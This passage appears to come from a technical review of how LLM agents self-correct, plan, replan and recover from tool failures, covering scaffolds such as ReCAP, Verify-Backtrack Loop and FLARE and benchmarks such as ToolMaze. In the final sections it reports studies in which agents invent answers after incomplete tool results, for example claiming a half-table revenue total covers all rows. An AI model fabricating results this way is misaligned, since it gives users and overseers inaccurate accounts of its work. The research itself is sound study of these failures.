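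The errors that stronger models still make may be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured error detection, location and correction separately. It found that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that strong models no longer make shallow mistakes, so the ones that remain are deeper. This is still a hypothesis, because the study compared so few models.

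An agent could avoid some of the damage by revising only doubtful answers. Zhang trained a small classifier to decide whether a second attempt was worthwhile, using signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. With Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On the causal test, however, the classifier left another Qwen model at 56.1%, although always revising would have raised it to 83.7%. These results are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm for every setting that the classifier had been tested on fresh data.

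*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a more successful system. The model judges its answer and, if it finds a fault, goes back to the faulty step and continues differently from there. Its judgements were right 70% to 87% of the time, and it corrected more answers than it made wrong. Over repeated rounds, though, it became worse at recognising correct answers that were still under review.

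The claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore too strong for current models. But asking a model to reconsider still does not reliably improve its work, and the risk that it will spoil correct work grows as the model gets better. The newest models in these comparisons date mostly from 2025, so these findings may not hold for later models.

### Reflection with a verifier

Models correct their errors much better when they are told what the errors are. In a second part of their experiment, Lee and colleagues told the models which checklist items they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1's score then rose from about 19% to 98.4% within five turns, and most of the other large models passed 90%. The checklist was based largely on reference answers, so few real tasks come with feedback this exact.

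Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, used tools that are more widely available. After a first answer, the model sends queries to a search engine or runs code, writes a critique based on the results, and revises. It does this up to three times. To find out how much the tool contributed, Gou and colleagues also had the model produce the evidence from memory. With ChatGPT, these were the percentages of answers that exactly matched the correct one on three sets of factual questions:

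| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Revised from memory | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Revised with a search engine | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |

Most of the gain came from the search engine. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of self-correction, because the model could have searched before giving its first answer. When Gou and colleagues started from a ReAct agent that had already searched, checking still raised the agent's score from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA, but lowered it slightly on HotpotQA.

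The tool made less difference for programs that solve mathematical problems. Revision raised ChatGPT's score on GSM8K from 72.5% to 78.2% with a code interpreter and to 77.0% without one. Neither a code interpreter nor a search engine is a verifier in the strict sense. An interpreter shows whether a program runs and what number it prints, but not whether that number answers the question. A search engine supplies evidence that the model still has to evaluate.

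Even a partial check can help. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated logic puzzles into formal rules and passed them to a solver, a program that searches for solutions. Average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 78.0% when the models could revise their rules after the solver's response. Models with stronger reasoning made better use of the feedback. The solver can detect faulty syntax and contradictions, but it doesn't detect rules that run without errors but misstate the puzzle, so the model has to notice those mistakes itself.

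### Reflection with ordinary observations

Most of what an agent reads during a long task is web pages, file listings, database records and messages confirming that an action has gone through. These are neither judgments of whether its work is correct nor its own assessments.

*Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) reports that agents tend to misjudge their own output even after seeing concrete results from the environment. On tasks with several turns, they were underconfident in more than 44% of cases, doubting work that was correct. As in Zhang's formula, excessive doubt matters because an agent that mistrusts good work may replace it with something worse. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) reports that extra reflection on tool results greatly changed how agents extracted information but improved the outcome only modestly, within a fixed number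 of retries.

Silent errors are the hardest to catch this way. For example, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line receives a message that the change succeeded. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) found that, without help, the best of 12 models fully recovered from only 16% of such natural errors.

Evidence is most limited for the longest tasks. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) points out that research on self-reflection has mainly examined single answers or short series of attempts. An agent that runs for many hours may accumulate more text than its model can read at once, and then has to judge its progress partly from its own summaries. An error in a summary can remain after the observation that would have exposed it is gone.

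Engineers can still use one part of Reflexion for continuous work, the hand-written rule that interrupts an agent when it keeps repeating itself. The rule needs no verifier or reset, and a similar rule would probably have stopped the office agent long before its 81st turn of waiting. It would only have detected that the agent was stuck, so the agent would still have had to find a better plan.

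## Making a plan first and revising it during execution

A ReAct agent has no separate plan, so its intentions are scattered through its earlier thoughts. A plan-and-execute agent first writes a list of steps or subgoals and then works through it. When something goes wrong, the list helps the agent identify the part that failed and change it without rethinking the rest. But the agent writes the list before it has most of the information it will find during the task, so its success depends heavily on how and when the scaffold revises the list.

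### Planner, executor, monitor and replanner

A plan-and-execute scaffold has four parts. The planner writes the list, the executor turns the current item into actions, the monitor compares the results with the plan, and the replanner revises what remains. One language model can play all four parts with different prompts, although some scaffolds use ordinary code for the monitor. In pseudocode:

```
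plan = planner(task)
while plan is not empty and steps remain:
    action = executor(task, plan[first], observations)
    observation = environment(action)
    verdict = monitor(plan, observation)
    if verdict is "item complete":
        remove plan[first]
    if verdict is "plan no longer fits":
        plan = replanner(task, plan, observation)
```

Without the last two lines, the executor could still react to results while working on an item, but those results would not change the plan. The loop also stops when the plan is empty, whether or not the task is complete, so a planner that omits an item can end the run too early.

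Two early systems revised their plans in different ways. AdaPlanner (2023) relies heavily on generated program code and keeps a single plan for the whole task, which it edits in response to feedback. ADaPT (as-needed decomposition and planning, 2024) alternates between an executor and a planner, which splits a subtask into smaller ones when the executor can't complete it. *RECAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in each approach. A single long plan can drift away from what is happening. ADaPT handles each subtask in its own context, so information from one subtask may not reach another, and the agent can repeat the same failure.

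### When to replan

The monitor can call for a revision at different moments, and each choice has its own cost:

| Trigger | Extra model calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| After every step or subtask | One revision each time | The model may change a plan that was working |
| After an explicit failure | Few | Silent errors go unnoticed |
| On a supervisor's judgement | One check per action, plus any revisions | The supervisor may misjudge the result |
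| On a failed precondition | One check per new goal, failure or major change | The model may not think of the precondition |

ReCAP, Zhang and colleagues' system, revises its plan after every subtask. The model writes a complete list of subtasks but attempts only the first. The environment carries out that subtask if it is a single action; otherwise, the same procedure breaks it into a more detailed list one level down. After each subtask succeeds or fails, the scaffold puts the remaining list from the level above back into the prompt, and the model revises it and continues. Without this step, the original plan would drop out of the prompt on a long task, because the prompt typically holds only the last 64 exchanges.

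Zhang and colleagues tested ReCAP with GPT-4o on Robotouille, a simulated kitchen, allowing one attempt per task. The minimum number of actions per recipe ranges from 10 to 57 in the synchronous version and from 21 to 82 in the asynchronous version, where cooking takes time and the agent should do other work while it waits. The agent may also find a cutting board occupied and have to change its plan. ReCAP achieved a 32% gain over the baselines in the synchronous version and 29% in the asynchronous one. Because ReCAP also differs from the baselines in its recursion and reminders, the experiment does not show how much its frequent revision contributed.

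A supervisor can make plan revisions rarer and smaller. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Task-Decoupled Planning, in which the supervisor is a language model that divides the task into a graph of subtasks and records their dependencies. A planner then works on one subtask at a time. It receives only that subtask's description, the actions taken on it so far, and the results of the subtasks it depends on. After every action, the supervisor checks whether the subtask is finished and whether its plan needs revision, and any revision stays within the subtask. The scaffold reconsiders the whole graph only after a batch of subtasks has finished.

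In one example, a traveller from Colorado Springs wanted to visit two cities in Illinois on a budget of $1,900. The agent found no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, so it replanned the transport subtask to consider other ways of travelling and left the accommodation subtask unchanged. Replanning only one subtask saves work, but a more expensive journey would leave less of the shared budget for hotels. The scaffold has to catch such conflicts later, when it reviews the graph or assembles the final itinerary.

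Li and colleagues compared their system with ReAct and with Plan-and-Act, which revises a plan for the whole task. They used HotpotQA, a set of text-based science experiments called ScienceWorld, and TravelPlanner, where an itinerary passes only if it meets every constraint:

| Model and method | HotpotQA, correct answers | ScienceWorld, average score out of 100 | TravelPlanner, fully valid itineraries |
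|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ReAct | 72% | 58.3 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Plan-and-Act | 57% | 45.4 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Task-Decoupled Planning | 73% | 56.2 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 73% | 50.6 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, Plan-and-Act | 48% | 49.7 | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o, Task-Decoupled Planning | 69% | 53.2 | 0% |

Local replanning clearly did better than global replanning on HotpotQA and also did better on ScienceWorld, but it had no consistent advantage over ReAct, which has no explicit plan to revise. On TravelPlanner, the DeepSeek version produced one valid itinerary in 120 attempts, so none of these methods would satisfy a user who needs every constraint met.

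Task-Decoupled Planning also wrote 82% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than Plan-and-Act on HotpotQA, and 70% to 75% fewer on ScienceWorld. These figures exclude the tokens the models read, which matters for a design where a supervisor examines every result. They also don't include ReAct.

The best evidence that the choice of trigger matters comes from an experiment with simulated household robots. In *ELHPlan* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote a short chain of actions for each of two robots and stated the chain's purpose. It put the word "replan" into the chain where it did not yet have enough information, such as when a robot was about to enter an unexplored room. Without this anticipatory replanning, the robots replanned only after failures or conflicts with each other, and they needed 44.4% more steps but 52.0% fewer tokens. Removing the chains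 altogether, so that the robots planned one step at a time, raised the number of steps by 62.9%.

This supports both planning several steps ahead and deciding in advance when to reconsider. But the experiment covered only ten tasks and measured how many steps the robots took, not how often they recovered from errors. The simulator also gave the planner the exact positions of the objects and robots it had observed, which is better feedback than most real robots get.

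The monitor that triggers replanning can be a simple program instead of a language model. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large model plans, and smaller vision-language-action models carry out each subtask by turning camera images and an instruction into robot movements. While it moves the robot, the smaller model also estimates its progress on the subtask as a number from 0 to 1. If the number stops rising, a simple program prompts the large model for a new plan.

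On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, this method made between 0.2 and 2 calls to the large model per episode after the initial plan, depending on which smaller model moved the robot. Having the large model inspect the scene every five steps took between 57 and 110 calls. The comparison does not measure success. The smaller model's progress estimate is imperfect because it learned to estimate progress from how much time had passed in each demonstration. In one run on another benchmark, the smaller models ended their subtasks before the objects were in place. The planner detected this and had them repeat the step.

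### A goal stack for missing preconditions

When a precondition is missing, the right action may fail because a step-by-step agent took it too early. Replacing it with another plausible action doesn't help. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by keeping the plan as a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal at the top. A ReAct agent works on the current goal.

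The scaffold runs a check called VERIFY whenever a new goal reaches the top, after a failed action, and after a significant change in the environment. The language model answers two questions: does the current goal contribute to the task, and is it possible now? The answers determine what happens to the stack:

- If the goal is complete, POP removes it.
- If the goal is useful but blocked, PUSH places the missing precondition above it.
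- If the goal does not serve the task, the scaffold backtracks, which means removing the goal and returning to the one below.

After two failures in a row on the same goal, the agent runs a further check called DIAGNOSE, which prompts the model to identify the cause. If a precondition is missing, the agent does a PUSH. If the fault is temporary, it tries again, and if the task was badly divided or the agent has reached a dead end, it backtracks. Limits on the number of retries, pushes and backtracks prevent the agent from revising its plan forever.

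In one test, an agent had to settle a shared dinner through simulated phone and payment apps. It needed to find its user's roommates, request their shares of a taxi fare, and pay a roommate named Nancy for the food. The stack changed as follows:

| Event | Response of the scaffold | Goals, from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts by searching the contacts for Nancy | | Settle the dinner |
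| The phone app returns error 401 because the agent has no access token | VERIFY finds the goal useful but blocked, and PUSH adds the login | Settle the dinner; log in |
| The agent logs in to both apps and receives its tokens | POP removes the login | Settle the dinner |
| The agent requests the taxi fare and pays Nancy | POP removes the completed task | |

With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, this agent passed all ten of the task's tests, while a ReAct agent using the same model passed one. The ReAct agent switched between unauthorised requests, login attempts with badly formatted arguments, and documentation searches until it ran out of steps.

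The example is easy for a verifier because error 401 is an explicit failure that points directly to the missing login. In the instructions for VERIFY, the designers also told the model to look only for a missing login when checking the whole task. They had therefore anticipated this precondition, and the example doesn't show that the method would discover an unfamiliar one.

The broader results are still favourable. Liu and colleagues tested three models on the household game ALFWorld, on ScienceWorld, and on the harder tasks of AppWorld, the set of simulated apps from the dinner example. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

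| Model and method | AppWorld, harder tasks | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ReAct | 8.6 | 81.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Verify-Backtrack Loop | 30.7 | 87.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 30.2 | 85.1 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o, Verify-Backtrack Loop | 31.7 | 94.8 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ReAct | 56.1 | 84.3 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Verify-Backtrack Loop | 60.0 | 94.8 | 71.6 |

On AppWorld, the smallest model gained 22 points and the two larger ones gained less than four. The larger models may have needed less help to notice a missing login. On ALFWorld, however, both larger models gained more than the smallest one, and on ScienceWorld DeepSeek-V3.2 gained almost as much, so the benefit isn't limited to weak models.

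A goal stack can also hurt performance. Qwen's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 76.1% when Liu and colleagues removed VERIFY and to 79.9% when they removed DIAGNOSE instead, both below the 81.3% of plain ReAct. The checks depend on the same model that acts, so a wrong judgement can put a useless goal on the stack.

The extra checks roughly doubled Qwen's token use per task on the harder AppWorld tasks. But many more attempts succeeded, so token use per completed task fell from about 2.6 million to 1.5 million. On ScienceWorld, token use per completed task rose from about 201,000 to 343,000.

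Backtracking changes an agent's plan but doesn't undo its actions. In another AppWorld task, the user wanted to request $13 from a friend named Stacy. An agent using ReflAct, a version of ReAct in which the agent reflects on its goal before each action, sent her money instead. The agent with the goal stack correctly made the request after backtracking from a failed search for her account. If it had sent the money, backtracking would have restored the goal of requesting $13 but left the payment in Stacy's account.

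### The greedy-reasoning argument

These scaffolds mostly revise a plan once trouble has appeared or become likely. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang and colleagues argue that the trouble starts earlier, in how a model chooses its actions. They describe step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy. In each state s, the agent scores every available action a by how good it looks at that moment, written u(s, a), and takes the highest-scoring one.

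They prove three propositions about such policies. The first is that there is no limit to how much reward a greedy agent can miss. Suppose the model ranks action A above action B, but A leads to a dead end and B leads to a reward of size M one step later. The greedy agent takes A and receives nothing, however large M is.

The second proposition is that considering more candidates does not remove the problem. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial plans, say five. If six dead ends score higher than the good action, beam search discards the good action at the first step and cannot recover it. The third proposition is that even one step of lookahead can be enough. An agent that simulates what follows each action finds the reward behind B and chooses B.

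These are worst-case results. The proofs take a set of scores and construct an environment in which those scores mislead, so they do not show how often a real model's preferences would mislead it. A model can also think about later consequences before it chooses, and its score then reflects more than immediate appeal.

Lookahead can fail in the same way if the reward lies just beyond its reach. Wang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps loses at least

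R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks three steps ahead in a 100-step task can therefore miss 24 such rewards.

To see how models behave in practice, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which, for example, a film is linked to its director. The model always received a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer. Some first steps were traps, which scored well but led away from the answer. The table compares greedy choice, beam search and simple lookahead with FLARE, the researchers' own method:

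| Method | Runs that began with a trap | Average step of the first error | Runs that recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

FLARE plans by simulating many possible futures. A language model proposes a few actions, and the scaffold explores what would follow from each, three steps deep by default. To decide which branch to explore next, it chooses the action with the highest value of

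Q(s, a) + c√(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)).

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that included the action, N(s) and N(s, a) count the visits to the state and the action, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. The language model scores whole simulated paths by comparing them, and FLARE uses these scores to update the value of the first action. FLARE then carries out only the best first action, observes the result, and plans again, so it can abandon the rest of its plan at every step.

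On CWQ, the harder of the two question sets in this analysis, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8% across four models and two agent frameworks. In one framework, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE reached 73.9%, compared with 68.6% for GPT-4o with greedy choice. In the other framework, their scores were nearly equal.

The diagnosis of greedy reasoning is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it rests on one model with 8 billion parameters and a setting where errors are unusually hard to undo. When the researchers forced the first step to be a trap, every method failed. Even FLARE recovered from only about 30% of first errors. A ReAct agent searching the web can usually return to an earlier page, so the 5.4% recovery rate may not apply to it.

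Wang and colleagues also tried FLARE on ALFWorld, where it raised a ReAct agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. This suggests that training can teach a model much of the foresight that FLARE adds through simulation, at least in a familiar game.

### Planning in simulation without revision

FLARE requires exact or estimated knowledge of what each action would do. In a known graph, the simulation is exact and requires only computation. An agent that uses live software has to predict how a tool will respond, because calling the tool to find out might change something.

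Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), in *MCP-Cosmos*, tested such predictions on 24 tasks that required tools from two or three different servers. Their plan-and-execute agents asked a language model to imagine the response to each tool call, used these imagined responses to choose a complete plan, and then ran it. The ReAct agent made real calls from the start. The first two rows of this table are scores out of 100, and the ranges cover six versions of the plan-and-execute agent:

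| | GPT-OSS-120B, ReAct | GPT-OSS-120B, plan first | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task fulfilment | 46.8 | 31.4–38.5 | 66.6 | 41.6–51.0 |
| Tool calls that succeeded | 77.7 | 100 | 83.7 | 100 |
| Tool calls per task | 7.0 | 1.5–2.8 | 29.8 | 1.1–7.9 |

The agents that planned first made no failed calls, but they completed less of the task than ReAct, which often made a bad call, read the error, and tried something else. ReAct's lead over the best plan-first agent grew from 8 points with the weaker model to almost 16 with the stronger one, which used many more calls to explore.

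Ganapavarapu and Patel's algorithm includes an optional step that revises the plan after a failed call, but they left it out of the experiment because they considered it too expensive. The plans therefore ran in an open loop, so the result mainly shows how much an agent loses when it can't use real feedback, and it isn't evidence against replanning. The extra calls might also be less acceptable if they made payments or deleted files. They mention tools of that kind as future work.

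### Explicit planners in household robots

A fairer comparison lets every agent revise its course. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) compared three planners using the same simulated robot, skills and language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The robot had to do seven kinds of household task, such as finding two packages, moving them to a particular table and putting scissors beside them. Across 1,350 episodes, the researchers varied what the robot remembered about the house, and they hid, removed or replaced objects.

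The ReAct version chose one skill at a time. In VLM-TAMP, a vision-language model proposed subgoals, and a symbolic planner used hand-written rules to find actions that would achieve them. Tru-POMDP kept a weighted set of guesses about the goal and the location of unseen objects, updated them after every action, and searched through possible futures. The results favoured ReAct:

| | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
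|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 45% | 32% | 33% |
| Average share of requirements met | 72% | 51% | 56% |
| Episodes with a missed precondition | 46.0% | 13.8% | 23.1% |
| Episodes with pointless repetition | 2.4% | 30.2% | 41.1% |
| Episodes in which the robot found an object but never put it in place | 12.9% | 34.9% | 30.4% |

The symbolic rules in VLM-TAMP probably helped it avoid missed preconditions, such as trying to pick up an object from across the room. But such an error usually wastes one action for ReAct, which can then walk to the object and try again. The explicit planners' errors had worse consequences. In some runs VLM-TAMP finished its list and stopped with the task incomplete. It could replan after a failed action but did not always check the overall goal once every item had succeeded. Tru-POMDP's model returned no usable guess about the goal in 17.8% of episodes, and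 the robot then stopped before doing anything.

Some of these faults come from the implementations, which Muriki and colleagues adapted from other systems. A final check of the whole task might reduce VLM-TAMP's deficit. The study therefore shows that an explicit plan does not guarantee better results with a recent model, but not that explicit planning is generally a mistake.

When an object was missing and the house contained no substitute, ReAct also sometimes kept exploring instead of giving up, and went back to places it had already searched. Its score for completing tasks efficiently fell by 14 points in these episodes, and by almost 19 when the object was inside a closed container such as a cupboard.

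Lei and colleagues show how much a planner depends on its executor. On LIBERO-Long, the strong vision-language-action model π0.5 completed 92.4% of tasks alone, but only 80.4% with an ordinary planner above it. The model had learned to perform whole tasks and often did so instead of following the planner's instructions. After they trained it to carry out short, separate instructions, it reached 96.0% without the planner and 97.2% with it, so most of the gain on this test came from a better executor.

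With the retrained models, the agent succeeded in 34% to 61% of the LIBERO-Long episodes in which it replanned. For π0.5, it replanned in 11.4% of episodes and succeeded in 61.4% of those. These numbers imply that at least 4.4% of all episodes failed, so they evidently come from different runs than the 97.2% success rate. Lei and colleagues do not report how many of the same episodes would have succeeded without a new plan, so the rates do not show how much replanning helped.

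Planning made a larger difference on a real robot arm. The full system succeeded in 35 of 60 trials, compared with 10 of 60 for π0.5 alone. The largest improvement, from 1 success in 20 to 13, came on a task in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a yellow one, put both back, and then stack the yellow cube on the red one. The table looks almost the same before each stack, so the camera image alone isn't enough to determine which stack comes next. The planner could determine this because it kept a record of the completed stages. On the longest task, which takes 24 separate instructions, the full system succeeded in 9 of 20 trials.

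## Replanning when tools fail or return false data

A plan can also fail because a tool breaks. The failure can be explicit, such as an error message, or silent, such as a wrong answer in the usual format. Researchers break tools on purpose to compare how agents handle the two kinds of failure.

### How a benchmark injects faults

The researchers put a small program between the agent and its tools. It passes most calls through unchanged, but when the agent makes a call the researchers have selected, the program returns an invented response. The agent might read that a function no longer exists, that a server is busy, or that an item costs −$50. Every model faces the same fault, and the researchers know in advance which responses to it would still complete the task.

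*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools for jobs such as booking flights, looking up share prices and sending emails. Each task takes 5 to 15 tool calls. A quarter of the tasks have only one route to the goal, and the rest offer a substitute for at least one tool or sequence of tools.

ToolMaze includes both explicit faults and silent errors, which it calls implicit. A fault is temporary if it affects only the first call, and permanent if it affects every call to that tool. The last column of this table is the average recovery rate of nine models after a warning that tools might fail:

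| Fault | Example | Right response | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, temporary | "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | Call the tool again | 81% |
| Explicit, permanent | "Tool Permanently Removed" | Take another route, or stop if there is none | 38% |
| Implicit, temporary | A negative price, once | Notice it and call again | 28% |
| Implicit, permanent | A negative price every time | Notice it, then take another route or stop | 18% |

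The recovery rate is the share of runs with a fault in which the agent made a valid response. Differences in this rate would matter a great deal on a long task. If each of 100 tool calls had a 1% chance of a fault, an agent that recovered from 81% of faults would complete all 100 calls without an unrecovered fault 83% of the time. An agent that recovered from 18% would do so 44% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the cost of recovery as

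1 − (fewest calls needed after the fault) / (calls actually made),

with a cost of 1 for a run that fails. An agent that makes ten calls where five would do has a cost of 0.5. The average was about a third for explicit temporary faults and above 70% for implicit permanent ones. Part of that rise simply reflects the lower success rate, because every failure counts as the maximum cost.

### Results by model, with and without a hint

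The next table gives the percentage of ToolMaze tasks that each model completed. The last two columns average the four types of fault:

| Model | No fault | Fault, standard prompt | Fault, prompt with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 21.9 | 42.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 27.3 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 26.4 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 31.2 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 31.1 | 40.8 |
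| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 19.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3 | 16.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The hint was that tools might fail, that the agent should check whether results were plausible, and that other combinations of tools might work. If nothing worked, the agent was to stop and report the problem. The gain was small for the weakest models but about 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's recovery rate for implicit temporary faults rose from 8% to 55%.

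Some of this gain comes from the scoring. When a tool failed permanently on a task with only one route, stopping counted as success, yet the standard prompt told the agent to complete every part of the task. With explicit permanent faults, the hint raised Gemini's success rate on single-route tasks from 9% to 60%, while its rate on the other tasks stayed at about 37%. The hint therefore helped Gemini stop when it should, but not find another route. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, more than two thirds of the gain in the same condition came from tasks that did have another route.

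Among the six openly available models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 more points of success on undisturbed tasks but only 4.9 more points of recovery. The six come from four developers and differ in many ways besides size, so this is weak evidence about its effect. The nine models are also at least a generation behind the best models of late 2026, which may recover more often.

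### Finding another route

An agent that knows a tool is gone still has to find a replacement. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions. One question asks for the staff who report to a manager with a given first name. The agent can answer it with a single function, or it can use one function to find the manager's ID and another to list the staff under that ID. The functions have names such as function_987, so the agent has to search their descriptions.

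The first time an agent tried a function from a correct solution, the benchmark disabled that function and told the agent to try a different one. Although another route always remained, all five models lost 36% to 45% of their original accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 71.4% to 41.1%, and GPT-4o from 60.5% to 38.4%.

The message was so plain that the agents are unlikely to have missed it. In more than half of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues put only three functions in the prompt, including all the necessary ones, the fault did little harm to Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy. With 81 functions, its accuracy under faults fell below 40%. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents search as much as whether they change plans. All five models tested are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, partly because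 of their cost.

When a task was impossible because only irrelevant functions were available, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying until it ran out of turns.

### Poor plans that still finish the task

An agent can find a way around a fault and still replan badly. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gave models a plan that had already gone wrong and the tool results so far, then asked for a diagnosis and a new plan. Its 10,626 cases cover 14 types of error. Most types are the agent's own mistakes, but timeouts and empty results can come from outside the agent.

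A language model graded most aspects of the answers. These are scores out of 100 on the harder cases, in which errors had spread over several rounds, next to the percentage of new plans that went on to finish the task:

| Model | Plan structure | Diagnosis | Replanning | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.5 | 71.1 | 57.0 | 93.0% |
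| GPT-5.2 | 55.2 | 80.8 | 41.6 | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.4 | 51.1 | 26.7 | 91.4% |

Replanning was the lowest of the three scores for every model in the study, although about 89% to 95% of the plans finished the task. A plan counts as finishing if it completes the task within the permitted number of rounds, whereas the replanning score also deducts points for needless changes, related errors left in place, and extra rounds.

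In one case, where the user wanted a vegetable garden layout, a tool call returned nothing because one of its arguments had the wrong type. The agent attributed the failure to an earlier step and restarted the whole workflow. It finished the task in 18 rounds instead of the ideal 6, for an efficiency score of 0.33 (ideal rounds divided by actual rounds). Even Claude Opus 4.6 had an average efficiency score of only 0.58 on the harder cases.

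The wasted rounds did no damage because a language model was simulating the tools. With live tools, a needless restart could send the same email twice. Guan and colleagues broke down two models' results by error type. One of the two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, handled faults from outside the agent about as well as other errors. On the easier cases, it scored 53 for replanning after timeouts and 55 after empty results, compared with 51 to 59 for other errors. It was worst at diagnosing redundant tool calls, which usually cause no visible failure.

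### Recovery and omission in a survival game

Newer models can also recover wastefully from errors. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 agents, running on models including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, into a shared survival game for seven hours. The agents could gather food, make equipment, build a house and explore dungeons. The game rejected impossible commands with an error message, so many of the faults were the agents' own mistakes.

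The agents eventually recovered from most of these explicit errors. Every agent that starved later found food, and every agent that tried to build on an unsuitable site later found a valid one, although the agent running on MiMo-V2.6-Pro received 468 rejections first. Stronger agents tended to read the rejections and promptly correct the scripts they had written to control their characters.

The agents did worse when no error prompted them. Twelve of the 14 filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and only four got past the first dungeon floor. Five built all 37 pieces of a shelter, which the game tracked with a counter. The guide's page on the shelter also explained how to fit a lock, which took two units of wood and one of stone, and three agents fitted one. The agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on when the counter reached 37.

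Lin and colleagues interpret this as a failure to retain details over a long run. But they told each agent only to read the guide and play, so leaving out the lock may have been a choice. The standard for recovery was also lenient, since an agent could succeed at any point in the seven hours. Each agent played only once, and a second game might have gone differently.

### How much the error message contributes

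These studies suggest that an error message does much of the work of recovery. However, they mostly compare different faults, which may also differ in how hard they are to overcome. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, isolated the effect of the response itself. Their agents worked with real files, databases and shell commands on questions with known answers. On 27 tasks, the researchers disrupted the same call each time and varied only what it returned:

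| Response to the call | Correct answer | False or unsupported answer | No answer, or an admission of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data are unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

An explicit message more than halved the share of false answers and raised the share of correct ones. In one run from the wider experiment, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported a total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows". The true total was $48,750.

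The effect varied by model. False answers fell from 25% to zero with DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. An instruction never to invent values reduced false answers after explicit errors but not after incomplete data. When data was incomplete, the tool had still returned a real result, so the instruction did not clearly apply.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured whether agents noticed a tool failure separately from whether they recovered from it. Across six models, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an error message and 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible false value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so they may have flagged some of the false values by chance.

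Asking the model to check every result did not help in Kraishan's experiment, whereas the ToolMaze hint helped strong models considerably. This is probably partly because Kraishan's false data were harder to spot. Kraishan changed numbers by 20% to 60% or dropped an item from a list, while many of the false values in ToolMaze were absurd. Kraishan also tested the request on only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

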